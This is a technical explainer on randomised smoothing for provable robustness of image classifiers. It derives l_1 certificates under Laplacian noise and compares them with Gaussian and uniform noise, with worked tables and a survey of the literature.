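# Laplacian Noise and f-Divergences in Randomised Smoothing: Certified Robustness to l_1 Perturbations for Black-Box Classifiers

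## What does randomised smoothing guarantee, and what does it assume about the model?

Randomised smoothing is a method for making a machine-learning classifier provably stable under small changes to its input. A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an existing classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a short proof shows that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. The type of noise determines which changes the guarantee covers. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, protects against changes that are small in Euclidean distance. Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, protects against changes to the input values whose absolute sizes add up to a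 small total.

Randomised smoothing addresses a weakness of neural network classifiers that became widely known in the early 2010s. An attacker can usually make a correctly classified image be misclassified by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read the sign as a yield sign.

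### Measuring a small change

A guarantee against small changes needs a measure of size. The input is a list of numbers x and the perturbation is a list δ of the same length, so the attacker submits x + δ. The l_1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes. The l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is Euclidean length. The l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change.

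At the usual resolution, a photograph from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 150,528 values, each with 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. To give a sense of scale, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) lists several changes whose l_2 norm is about 1 when the values run from 0 to 1. The table adds the other two norms and a last row in which every value moves by one step.

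| Change to the image | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value by 255 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 values by 80 steps | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 100 values by 25 steps | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 values by 8 steps | 31 | 0.99 | 0.031 |
| all 150,528 values by 1 step | 590 | 1.5 | 0.004 |

A change is small in l_1 when it affects few values and small in l_infinity when it alters each value only slightly. An l_1 guarantee of size 1 therefore covers changing one value across its full range, but not an invisible change of one intensity step to every value in the picture. All three norms are rough measures of whether two images look the same. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can be far from the original in every one of them.

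### Defences and certificates

Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical, meaning that someone proposes a training method or a filter and finds that it withstands known attacks. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. But a new attack can defeat a defence that withstood earlier ones. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, multi-step attacks got round it, defensive distillation countered those, and further attacks then broke distillation. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that stronger attacks eventually broke most empirical defences.

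A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given input, up to a stated size, changes the classifier's answer. *RRISE* (2026) notes that the proof holds however the perturbation is produced, so it also covers attacks that have not yet been invented. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified answer is stable, but an answer the method fails to certify may be stable too.

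Complete methods can determine whether any perturbation of a given size changes a network's prediction, but they need access to the network's internal structure. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs on inputs the user chooses, so it applies to very large models and to models behind a commercial interface.

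The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input; smoothing will certify it everywhere, although it is useless. An adversarial example can also be certified for the wrong class. If the attacker could have moved the input by at most r, and the system certifies the input it received at radius r or more, then the original input would have got the same answer. Because certified answers can be wrong, researchers usually report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the system both classifies correctly and certifies to at least r. Computing it requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have.

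### The smoothed classifier

The original model is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f gives most often when noise ε is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The smoothing distribution is the distribution of the noisy inputs x + ε. With Gaussian noise it is round and centred on x, and the scale σ sets its width. The top-class probability, p, is the probability that f returns the winning class on a draw from this distribution. The certified radius is a distance from x within which g's answer provably does not change.

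Voting helps because f can change abruptly between nearby inputs, while p cannot. The base classifier may give a wrong class in a tiny region right next to x, and an attacker who finds that region defeats f. But the region holds almost none of the cloud, so it hardly affects the vote. When the attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ. The old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each class can change only gradually. The proof has to bound how much the shares can change for a given δ.

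### The worst model that fits the votes

The proof uses only one fact about f, the probability p that it returns the winning class, A, on noisy copies of x. It assumes nothing about f's architecture, training or smoothness, and f may even be random. Many different functions have the same p at x, and a black-box certificate has to hold for all of them. The proof therefore considers the base classifier with this p that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. If that classifier still returns A more than half the time, so does f, and g returns A at x + δ.

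The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies this worst classifier. On the old cloud, around x, the classifier may return something other than A with probability at most 1 − p. It does the most damage by making these errors at points that are rare in the old cloud and common in the new one. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the density of the new cloud at a point by the density of the old cloud there. The worst classifier errs where the ratio is largest and works downwards until its errors reach probability 1 − p on the old cloud. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) recalls a standard way to set this out as a fractional knapsack problem, in which a sack of limited capacity is filled with whatever gives the most value per unit of weight.

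For example, suppose noisy inputs can land in three regions, with probabilities 70%, 20% and 10% around x, and 40%, 30% and 30% around x + δ. Dividing each region's probability around x + δ by its probability around x gives ratios of about 0.57, 1.5 and 3. If p is 80%, the classifier can err on up to 20% of noisy inputs around x. In the worst case, these errors fill the last region, which has probability 30% around x + δ, and half of the middle region, which adds another 15%. Class A still gets 55% of the vote at x + δ, so the certificate holds. If p is 75%, the same calculation leaves A with 47.5%, and the certificate fails.

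For Gaussian noise the sum has a clean answer. The likelihood ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 norm. It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore returns A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ and something else on the far side. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian of width σ, so for A to have probability p the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the shift the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the probability of A falls to

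Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The lower bound on the top class's probability under a perturbation δ stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so Cohen and colleagues' certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, 0.99 gives 1.16 and 0.999 gives 1.55. Gaussian noise is distributed equally in all directions, so the radius is the same in every direction and the certified region is an l_2 ball. Laplacian noise has a different likelihood ratio, and the same argument gives a closed-form radius in l_1.

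With more than two classes, A can win with less than half the vote, and the full theorem gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Yang and colleagues point out that implementations almost always set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula again. Cohen and colleagues found that this reduces the radius only slightly, because the remaining votes tend to go to a single other class.

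The Gaussian radius is tight. For any δ longer than R, the half-space classifier just described is consistent with the observed p and changes its smoothed answer, so no method that knows only the class probabilities can certify more. Because the guarantee treats the model as a black box, it must cover this worst case, but a real network is rarely that bad. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier outside its certified radii and found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. They also constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, yet for which the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

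### Where the method came from

Voting over noisy copies was a heuristic until Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee in 2018, with a system called PixelDP. Their proof used differential privacy, a framework that adds randomness to database queries so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of answers. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. PixelDP produced the first certificates for a large network on ImageNet, with 60% certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.1. Later that year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained larger radii by replacing the privacy inequality with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Both bounds were loose. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight bound for Gaussian noise with the Neyman-Pearson argument.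 At an l_2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, they reached 49% certified accuracy, compared with 16% for PixelDP, but they also used a different network, so the better theorem does not account for all of the difference.

### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, and most later work follows their procedure:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x, typically 100, and run the base classifier on them. Take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
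2. Draw a large number n of fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many the base classifier assigns to A. Call the count k.
3. Turn k into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α, typically 0.001. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the value of p at which a count of k or more would turn up with probability exactly α.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

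The second batch has to be fresh because a class may lead a small sample partly by luck, and reusing those counts would inflate the bound. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the true probability of the guessed class is then usually below one half, and the procedure abstains in step 4.

Suppose the model classifies 99,000 of 100,000 copies as A. The lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius 2.29σ, against 2.33σ if p were known to be 0.99. The loss is small here, but sampling also caps the radius. If the model classifies all n copies as A, the best available bound is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. The certified radius then cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a model that returns A everywhere and is robust at any distance. The cap rises slowly with n, from about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples to 3.2σ with 10,000. Curves of certified accuracy against radius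 drop abruptly to zero at the cap. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, and *RRISE* estimates over 1,500 GPU-hours to certify the 50,000 images of an ImageNet evaluation.

The theorem is exact, and the failure probability α comes entirely from the sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated, because the cap is α^(1/n) and keeping it fixed requires n to grow only with the logarithm of 1/α. Moving from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100,000 takes about 1.7 times as many samples. Sampling cannot bring the rate to exactly zero, so anyone who needs that has to use a deterministic method.

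A system often needs only the winning class. For this, Cohen and colleagues give a routine that takes less compute and abstains when the top two classes are too close to call. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain, without causing a wrong answer, by pushing an input close to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly even. The attacker may know everything about the model but not the noise, which the system draws afresh for each query after the attacker has chosen a perturbation.

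### A useful radius needs a model that works under noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the certified radius is large only if p is high, and p measures how well f does on noisy inputs. Ordinary classifiers do badly on these inputs because they look nothing like the images in a normal training set. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an input far from where it started. For an ImageNet image and σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an l_2 length of about 194, while the certified radius with 100,000 samples cannot exceed 1.9, so the noise masks any perturbation within that radius.

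The simplest remedy is to train f on images with the same kind and scale of noise as the vote uses. Lecuyer and colleagues did this and reported near-zero certified accuracy without it. Li and colleagues added a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and its noisy copy. Wider noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image, so ordinary accuracy falls even with noise training. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet model for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had 67% ordinary accuracy, while their best for a radius of 3 used σ = 1 and had 44%. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) argue that the need for retraining weakens the claim that smoothing works on any existing model, since the theorem applies to an off-the-shelf classifier but typically certifies very little for it.

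Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, avoided retraining by putting a denoiser, a separate network that removes the noise, in front of a fixed classifier and treating the pair as the base classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier f. They trained the denoiser so that the classifier's answer on the cleaned image would match its answer on the original. When they had no access to the classifier's internals, they trained against substitute classifiers. On ImageNet at an l_2 radius of 0.5, a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, had a certified accuracy of 4% with no denoiser, 31% with one trained on substitutes and 33% with one trained on the classifier itself. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%. They also used the method to certify predictions from commercial image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon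 and Clarifai.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, then replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. They rescaled the noisy image, picked the step of the diffusion process with the same noise level, and denoised in a single pass. The full multi-step process gave worse results, which they attribute to the fresh noise each step adds. Using an off-the-shelf classifier without retraining, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at an l_2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. Some of that gain probably comes from a much larger classifier and extra training data. At a radius of 3, the method was 7 points behind the best models trained on noisy images.

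Denoising with diffusion models remains a standard way to build base classifiers, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses it. These models learn to remove Gaussian noise, so the method does not carry over unchanged to Laplacian noise, which has a different distribution.

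## How does Laplacian noise give a certificate against l_1 perturbations?

Laplacian noise gives a certificate because moving its centre changes the noise density by a limited factor at every point, and that limit depends only on the l_1 norm of the move. For a single input value the density is exp(−|u|/b)/(2b), where u is the noise and b the scale. It has a sharp peak at zero and loses the same proportion of its height with every further unit of distance. Randomised smoothing adds independent noise to each of the d input values, so the densities multiply to

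q(u) = (2b)^(−d) exp(−‖u‖₁/b),

where ‖u‖₁ is the l_1 norm of the whole noise vector.

### A ceiling on the likelihood ratio

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, and let r be the l_1 norm of δ. At a point z, the likelihood ratio between the new cloud and the old one is

exp( (‖z − x‖₁ − ‖z − x − δ‖₁)/b ).

The exponent depends on the difference between z's distances to the old and new centres. By the triangle inequality, these distances differ by at most r, the distance between the centres. The ratio therefore lies between exp(−r/b) and exp(r/b) for every z.

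The probability that the base classifier returns a given class is the noise density added up over all the inputs where it returns that class. A shift of l_1 size r multiplies the density at each point by a factor between 1/K and K, where K = exp(r/b), so the same limits apply to the probability of each class. With b = 1, a shift of size 0.1 changes each probability by a factor of at most 1.11, and a shift of size 1 by at most 2.72.

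Laplacian noise bounds the likelihood ratio between the shifted and original noise, but Gaussian noise does not. The logarithm of the Laplacian density falls linearly on each side of the peak with slope 1/b, so a shift of r changes it by at most r/b. The logarithm of the Gaussian density gets steeper with distance from the centre. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and a shift of length 1, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 at one unit from the old centre in the direction of the shift, 90 at five units and about 13,000 at ten. Noise rarely lands that far out, but the large ratios matter for rare classes. This shift can make a class with a probability of one in a million 87 times as likely under Gaussian noise, but at most 2.72 times as likely under Laplacian noise with b = 1.

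### The certificate from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues turned this ceiling into a certificate with PixelDP, their system based on differential privacy. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output on one database is in S) ≤ K · P(output on the other is in S) + s,

where K is a factor not far above 1 and s is a small allowance. PixelDP treats two images as neighbouring databases if the distance between them is at most r. For l_1 distance, Laplacian noise satisfies the inequality with K = exp(r/b) and s = 0. Gaussian noise needs a positive s to cover the far points where the likelihood ratio exceeds K. Any computation on the output of a private algorithm is also private, so the inequality still holds after a neural network has processed the noisy image, however large the network.

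Lecuyer and colleagues then bounded the leading class A and its rivals separately. Let p_A be the probability of A at x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. After the shift, A has probability at least p_A/K, and every other class has probability at most K·p_B. Class A still leads if p_A/K is greater than K·p_B, which means that K² must be less than p_A/p_B. Substituting exp(r/b) for K gives the certified radius

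R = (b/2) log(p_A/p_B),

where log is the natural logarithm. The same inequality holds for average scores between 0 and 1, so PixelDP can average the network's class scores instead of counting votes. It can also add the noise after an early layer of the network. The noise scale then has to grow in proportion to how much that layer can magnify a perturbation, and PixelDP constrains the layer during training to keep this factor fixed.

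### Accounting for every vote

Li and colleagues found a larger radius in most cases by using Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average under Q. A higher order gives more weight to the points where P most exceeds Q.

Their argument compares two quantities. One is the smallest divergence between two sets of class probabilities that have different winners, which depends only on p_A, p_B and α. The other is the divergence between the old and new clouds. When the attacker changes one input value by r, this is

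(1/(α − 1)) log( (α/(2α − 1)) exp((α − 1)r/b) + ((α − 1)/(2α − 1)) exp(−αr/b) ).

Running a classifier on both clouds cannot increase the divergence between them. If the clouds diverge by less than a change of winner requires, the winner stays the same. As α goes to infinity, the divergence between the clouds tends to r/b, and the amount required for a change of winner tends to −log(1 − p_A + p_B). The certified radius is therefore

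R = −b log(1 − p_A + p_B).

High-order Rényi divergences work well with Laplacian noise. With b = 1 and two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the certified l_1 radius is 1.42 at order 2 and 1.61 at infinite order.

The Rényi divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, so this radius uses the same bound on that ratio as PixelDP's and can be derived with simple arithmetic. After the shift, each class other than A is at most K times as likely as before, so together these classes have probability at most K(1 − p_A), and class A has at least 1 − K(1 − p_A). The runner-up has at most K·p_B. Class A therefore stays ahead as long as K is less than 1/(1 − p_A + p_B), and taking logarithms gives the formula above.

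### The tight radius

Li and colleagues presented the l_1 result as an extension of their Gaussian theorem and concentrated on l_2. Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019), in *l_1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates*, studied the l_1 case in its own right and proved that the radius is the largest possible when there are two classes. The result also covers the usual practice of treating all votes against A as votes for a single rival. With p for the top-class probability and p_B = 1 − p, the radius is

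R = −b log(2(1 − p)).

The proof that this radius is safe takes three steps:

1. At x, the base classifier returns something other than A with probability 1 − p.
2. After a shift of l_1 norm r, that probability is at most exp(r/b)(1 − p).
3. This is below one half whenever r < −b log(2(1 − p)), so A keeps its majority.

The radius R is tight if some base classifier has the observed p at x and its smoothed answer changes just beyond R. One such classifier looks at a single input value and returns A if that value is at most R above its level in x, and B otherwise. Laplacian noise exceeds R with probability ½ exp(−R/b) = 1 − p, so this classifier returns A with probability exactly p at x. If an attacker raises the same value by any r greater than R, the noisy values are centred above the threshold, so more than half of them are classified as B and the smoothed classifier returns B. A certificate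 based only on p must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot cover any radius larger than R.

### The likelihood ratio as a one-dimensional variable

Teng and colleagues proved their result with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Cohen and colleagues had used for Gaussian noise. The lemma depends only on the likelihood ratio at each noisy input. The logarithm of that ratio is a single number, so a question about noise in thousands of dimensions becomes one about a one-dimensional random variable. This variable is continuous under Gaussian noise but mixed under Laplacian noise, meaning it is continuous over a range but also takes certain exact values with positive probability.

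The table shows the case in which the attacker raises one input value by r, where u is the noise on that value.

| Noise u | Probability around x | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | ½ | exp(−r/b) |
| between 0 and r | ½ − ½ exp(−r/b) | rises steadily from exp(−r/b) to exp(r/b) |
| r or above | ½ exp(−r/b) | exp(r/b) |

The worst classifier consistent with p makes its errors where the ratio is largest, which is the region where u is at least r. If the error probability 1 − p is at most ½ exp(−r/b), all the errors fit in that region and become K times as likely after the shift. This condition is equivalent to r ≤ R, so at every distance up to the certified radius, the error probability can grow by the full factor K that the short proof allows for.

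Beyond R, the errors spill into the middle region, where the ratio is lower, and the worst case gets worse more slowly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, calculated it exactly. They searched over all functions with values between 0 and 1 that have the observed average at x, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the average. The smallest possible probability of A after an l_1 shift of size r is

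- 1 − exp(r/b)(1 − p) if r is at most R,
- exp(−r/b)/(4(1 − p)) if r is greater than R.

With b = 1 and p = 0.9, the lower bound is 0.73 at r = 1, 0.50 at r = 1.61, 0.34 at r = 2 and 0.12 at r = 3.

These figures assume that the attacker puts the whole change into one input value, which does the most damage. If the attacker splits the change between two values, the probability that the ratio reaches its maximum halves, to ¼ exp(−r/b), and the worst classifier's errors can no longer all lie where the ratio is at its maximum. With b = 1 and p = 0.9, a change split equally between two values cannot alter the answer until its total size passes 1.96, compared with 1.61 for a change to one value. The safe region is therefore larger than the certified l_1 ball, which touches the region's edge only at the ball's corners.

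### When the runner-up has its own estimate

Teng and colleagues also give a formula for the case in which p_A and p_B are separate estimates:

R = max{ (b/2) log(p_A/p_B), −b log(1 − p_A + p_B) }.

The formula takes the larger of the PixelDP radius and the radius of Li and colleagues. The PixelDP radius corresponds to a lower bound of p_A/K on the probability of A after the shift, and Li and colleagues' radius corresponds to a lower bound of 1 − K(1 − p_A). The prediction remains A if either bound is greater than K·p_B.

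The PixelDP radius is larger when A is the top class and the remaining probability is spread over many classes. With b = 1, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.69, while the other radius is 0.36. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the other radius is always larger, except at p_A = ½, where both are zero.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) extends the formula to Laplacian noise with a different scale for each input value. The smallest scale replaces b, because the attacker can put the whole change into the value with the least noise.

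### What the privacy bound gives away

The table compares the two certificates for b = 1 and p_B = 1 − p.

| Top-class probability p | PixelDP radius | Tight radius | Tight radius divided by PixelDP radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 6.21 | 1.80 |

The privacy argument certifies a smaller radius than the tight certificate because it lets A's probability fall and the runner-up's rise by the full factor K at the same time. Suppose p = 0.9 and the shift is 1.10, so K is 3. The argument allows A to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the runner-up to rise from 0.1 to 0.3, so it can't certify any larger shift. But with only two classes the probabilities must add up to 1, so if the runner-up rises to 0.3, A still has 0.7. The tight certificate uses this constraint and holds until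 the runner-up reaches one half, at a shift of 1.61.

The gap widens as the classifier becomes more reliable. Each tenfold reduction in the error probability adds 2.30b to the tight radius but only about 1.15b to the PixelDP radius, so the ratio between them approaches 2. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compared both formulas on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the tight one gave stronger certificates on both. The paper also derived an l_1 certificate from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead of taking its maximum. That certificate was slightly weaker than PixelDP's.

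Estimating p from samples reduces the radius only slightly here too. At a failure probability of 0.001, 99,000 votes for A out of 100,000 give a tight radius of 3.82b, compared with 3.91b if p were known to be 0.99. The radius reaches its maximum of 8.9b when all 100,000 votes are for A.

For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the tight radius is 1.96 if b = 0.5 and p = 0.99. This covers a change of one intensity step, 1/255, in up to 498 of those values.

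### The same formula for other noise

Yang and colleagues showed that the tight Laplacian radius is a special case of a general theorem. They bound how fast the error probability e can grow as the input moves away from x in tiny steps. For Laplacian noise, the maximum growth rate is e/b per unit of l_1 distance, because the logarithm of the density has slope 1/b. The error probability therefore grows at most exponentially, and to rise from 1 − p to one half it needs a distance of at least b log(1/(2(1 − p))), which is the tight radius.

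The theorem covers independent noise with a density proportional to exp(−φ(u)) on each input value, where φ is convex and symmetric about zero. Statisticians call such noise log-concave. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the noise on one value, so that F(t) is the probability that the noise is at most t. The fastest possible growth of e is then the height of the density at the point t that the noise exceeds with probability e. Adding up the distance for each small increase in e, from 1 − p to one half, gives

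R = F⁻¹(p).

The certified l_1 radius is therefore the level that the noise on a single input value stays below with probability p.

Convexity makes the likelihood ratio for a small shift largest in the tail of the noise. If we split the whole shift into tiny steps, the worst place for the errors is therefore the same tail at every step, and the worst cases for the steps add up to the worst case for the whole shift. The classifier that looks at one input value again shows that the radius is tight.

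The theorem gives these tight l_1 radii for three common kinds of noise:

| Noise on each input value | Tight l_1 radius |
|---|---|
| Laplacian, scale b | −b log(2(1 − p)) |
| Gaussian, scale σ | σΦ⁻¹(p) |
| uniform between −λ and λ | λ(2p − 1) |

The l_1 radius certified with Gaussian noise is the same as the l_2 radius of Cohen and colleagues, because the most damaging l_1 change alters a single value, and such a change has the same size in both norms.

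The growth limit holds for each class separately, so it also applies when p_A and p_B are separate estimates. After a shift of size r, the probability of A is at least F(F⁻¹(p_A) − r), and the probability of any other class is at most F(F⁻¹(p_B) + r). Class A stays ahead as long as r is less than

½(F⁻¹(p_A) − F⁻¹(p_B)),

which has the same form as the full Gaussian theorem. For Laplacian noise with p_A at most one half, this is exactly the PixelDP radius, so the privacy argument loses nothing in that case. With p_A above one half it becomes −(b/2) log(4·p_B·(1 − p_A)). That is larger than both terms in the general formula of Teng and colleagues whenever p_B is less than 1 − p_A. With b = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.01, it certifies a radius of 2.76, while their formula gives 2.25.

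## Does Laplacian noise certify more than Gaussian or uniform noise?

Laplacian noise certifies the largest l_1 radius when the base classifier is almost always right on noisy copies of the input. When the classifier is right less often, uniform noise certifies a larger radius. In the main published comparison on image benchmarks, uniform noise performed better at every radius.

### Uniform noise

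Uniform noise adds to each input value a number drawn evenly from the range −λ to λ, so the noisy inputs fill a cube of side 2λ centred on x. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives the l_1 radius for this noise as a worked example. When the attacker moves the input, the cube moves with it. The density is constant inside each cube, so the likelihood ratio is zero where only the old cube reaches, 1 where the two overlap and infinite where only the new cube reaches. The worst base classifier always returns A in the region covered only by the old cube, because the shifted noise never lands there, and never returns A in the region covered only by the new cube. If the new cube leaves a fraction s of the old one uncovered, the probability of A drops from p to p − s.

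An attacker who raises one input value by r uncovers a slab that makes up r/(2λ) of the old cube. Spreading the same total over several values uncovers slightly less, because the slabs overlap. Class A therefore keeps a probability of at least p − r/(2λ), which is more than one half as long as

r < λ(2p − 1).

With λ = 1 and p = 0.9, the certificate holds up to a shift of 0.8, at which point A has lost 0.4 of the vote.

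In the differential privacy inequality, Laplacian noise has a factor K above 1 and no allowance s, so an attacker can multiply the error probability by up to K. Uniform noise has K = 1 and an allowance of r/(2λ), so an attacker can add up to that amount to the error probability. Multiplying does little harm when the error probability is tiny, but when a fixed amount is added, A loses the same number of votes whether it starts with 60% or 99%.

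For the same reason, the uniform radius can't exceed λ. Even if the base classifier returns A on every noisy copy of x, shifting one input value by λ moves half the cube into a region where the classifier's output is unknown. Lee and colleagues called the certificate "inadequate" because of this cap and went on to consider other kinds of noise.

### The three radii at equal variance

To compare kinds of noise fairly, Yang and colleagues give each distribution the same variance σ², the average squared noise per input value. Laplacian noise then has scale b = σ/√2 and uniform noise has λ = √3·σ. With these values, the three tight formulas give the following l_1 radii, in units of σ. The last row uses the highest lower bound on p that 100,000 samples can give at a failure probability of 0.001.

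| Top-class probability p | Gaussian | Laplacian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 1.73 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 6.28 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to p ≈ 0.933, Gaussian noise from there to about 0.954, and Laplacian noise above that. At p = 0.6, a close vote, the uniform radius is more than twice the Laplacian one.

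The crossings follow from the shape of the noise on a single input value. For all three types of noise, the certified radius is the distance from the centre of the noise to the worst classifier's threshold on that value. When p is just above one half, the threshold is close to the centre, and a small shift moves votes across it in proportion to the density there. Laplacian noise has the highest density at the centre, 0.71 for σ = 1, against 0.40 for Gaussian noise and 0.29 for uniform noise, so its threshold is closest. When p is close to 1, the threshold is far from the centre. Laplacian noise has the heaviest tail, so its threshold is farthest away, while uniform noise has no tail.

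At the sampling limit, the Laplacian radius is 1.6 times the Gaussian one and 3.6 times the uniform one. It is still the largest with far fewer samples. With 1,000 noisy copies, all classified as A, the radius is 3.03σ for Laplacian noise, 2.46σ for Gaussian and 1.71σ for uniform. But only inputs that the base classifier gets right on practically every noisy copy benefit.

Uniform noise can still certify large radii despite the cap, provided the noise is wide enough. Certifying a radius of 4 requires λ greater than 4, which means a σ above 2.3. How much p falls under the wider noise depends on the network and can't be calculated from the radius formulas.

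### Why a cube is the best shape

Yang and colleagues asked which noise is best against a given type of attack, starting with noise spread evenly over a set S of volume 1. As with the cube, a shift lowers the probability of class A by at most the fraction of S that it uncovers. For a short shift, this fraction is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow S casts in that direction. Pushing a pencil along its length uncovers almost nothing, while pushing it sideways uncovers a long strip. The attacker will choose the direction with the largest shadow, so the best S is the one whose largest shadow is as small as possible.

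For an l_1 attacker and a convex S, the worst direction is always along a coordinate axis, which means changing a single input value. In two dimensions, a square of area 1 with its sides along the axes has shadows of length 1. A disc of the same area has shadows of 1.13, and a diamond, which is the l_1 ball, has shadows of 1.41 along the axes. The square is optimal, as is the cube in every dimension, because the Loomis-Whitney inequality implies that the axis shadows of any set of volume 1 multiply to at least 1, so the largest is at least 1. The other shapes get worse as the dimension grows, with the ball's shadow approaching √e, about 1.65, and the l_1 ball's approaching e, about 2.72.

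These shapes matter for ordinary noise too. Gaussian noise has constant density on a sphere around x, and Laplacian noise has constant density on the surface of an l_1 ball. Of the three shapes, the l_1 ball gives the worst protection against l_1 attacks, though it seems the natural choice.

Yang and colleagues call the optimal shape the Wulff crystal of the attack, after the physicist George Wulff, who in 1901 described the shape a crystal takes to minimise its surface energy for a given volume. The Wulff crystal is constructed by treating each corner of the attacker's unit ball as a line segment and adding the segments together. The corners of the l_1 ball lie on the axes, so their segments add up to a cube. For l_2 the Wulff crystal is the ball itself. For l_infinity it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and a polytope too complicated to sample from easily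 in higher dimensions.

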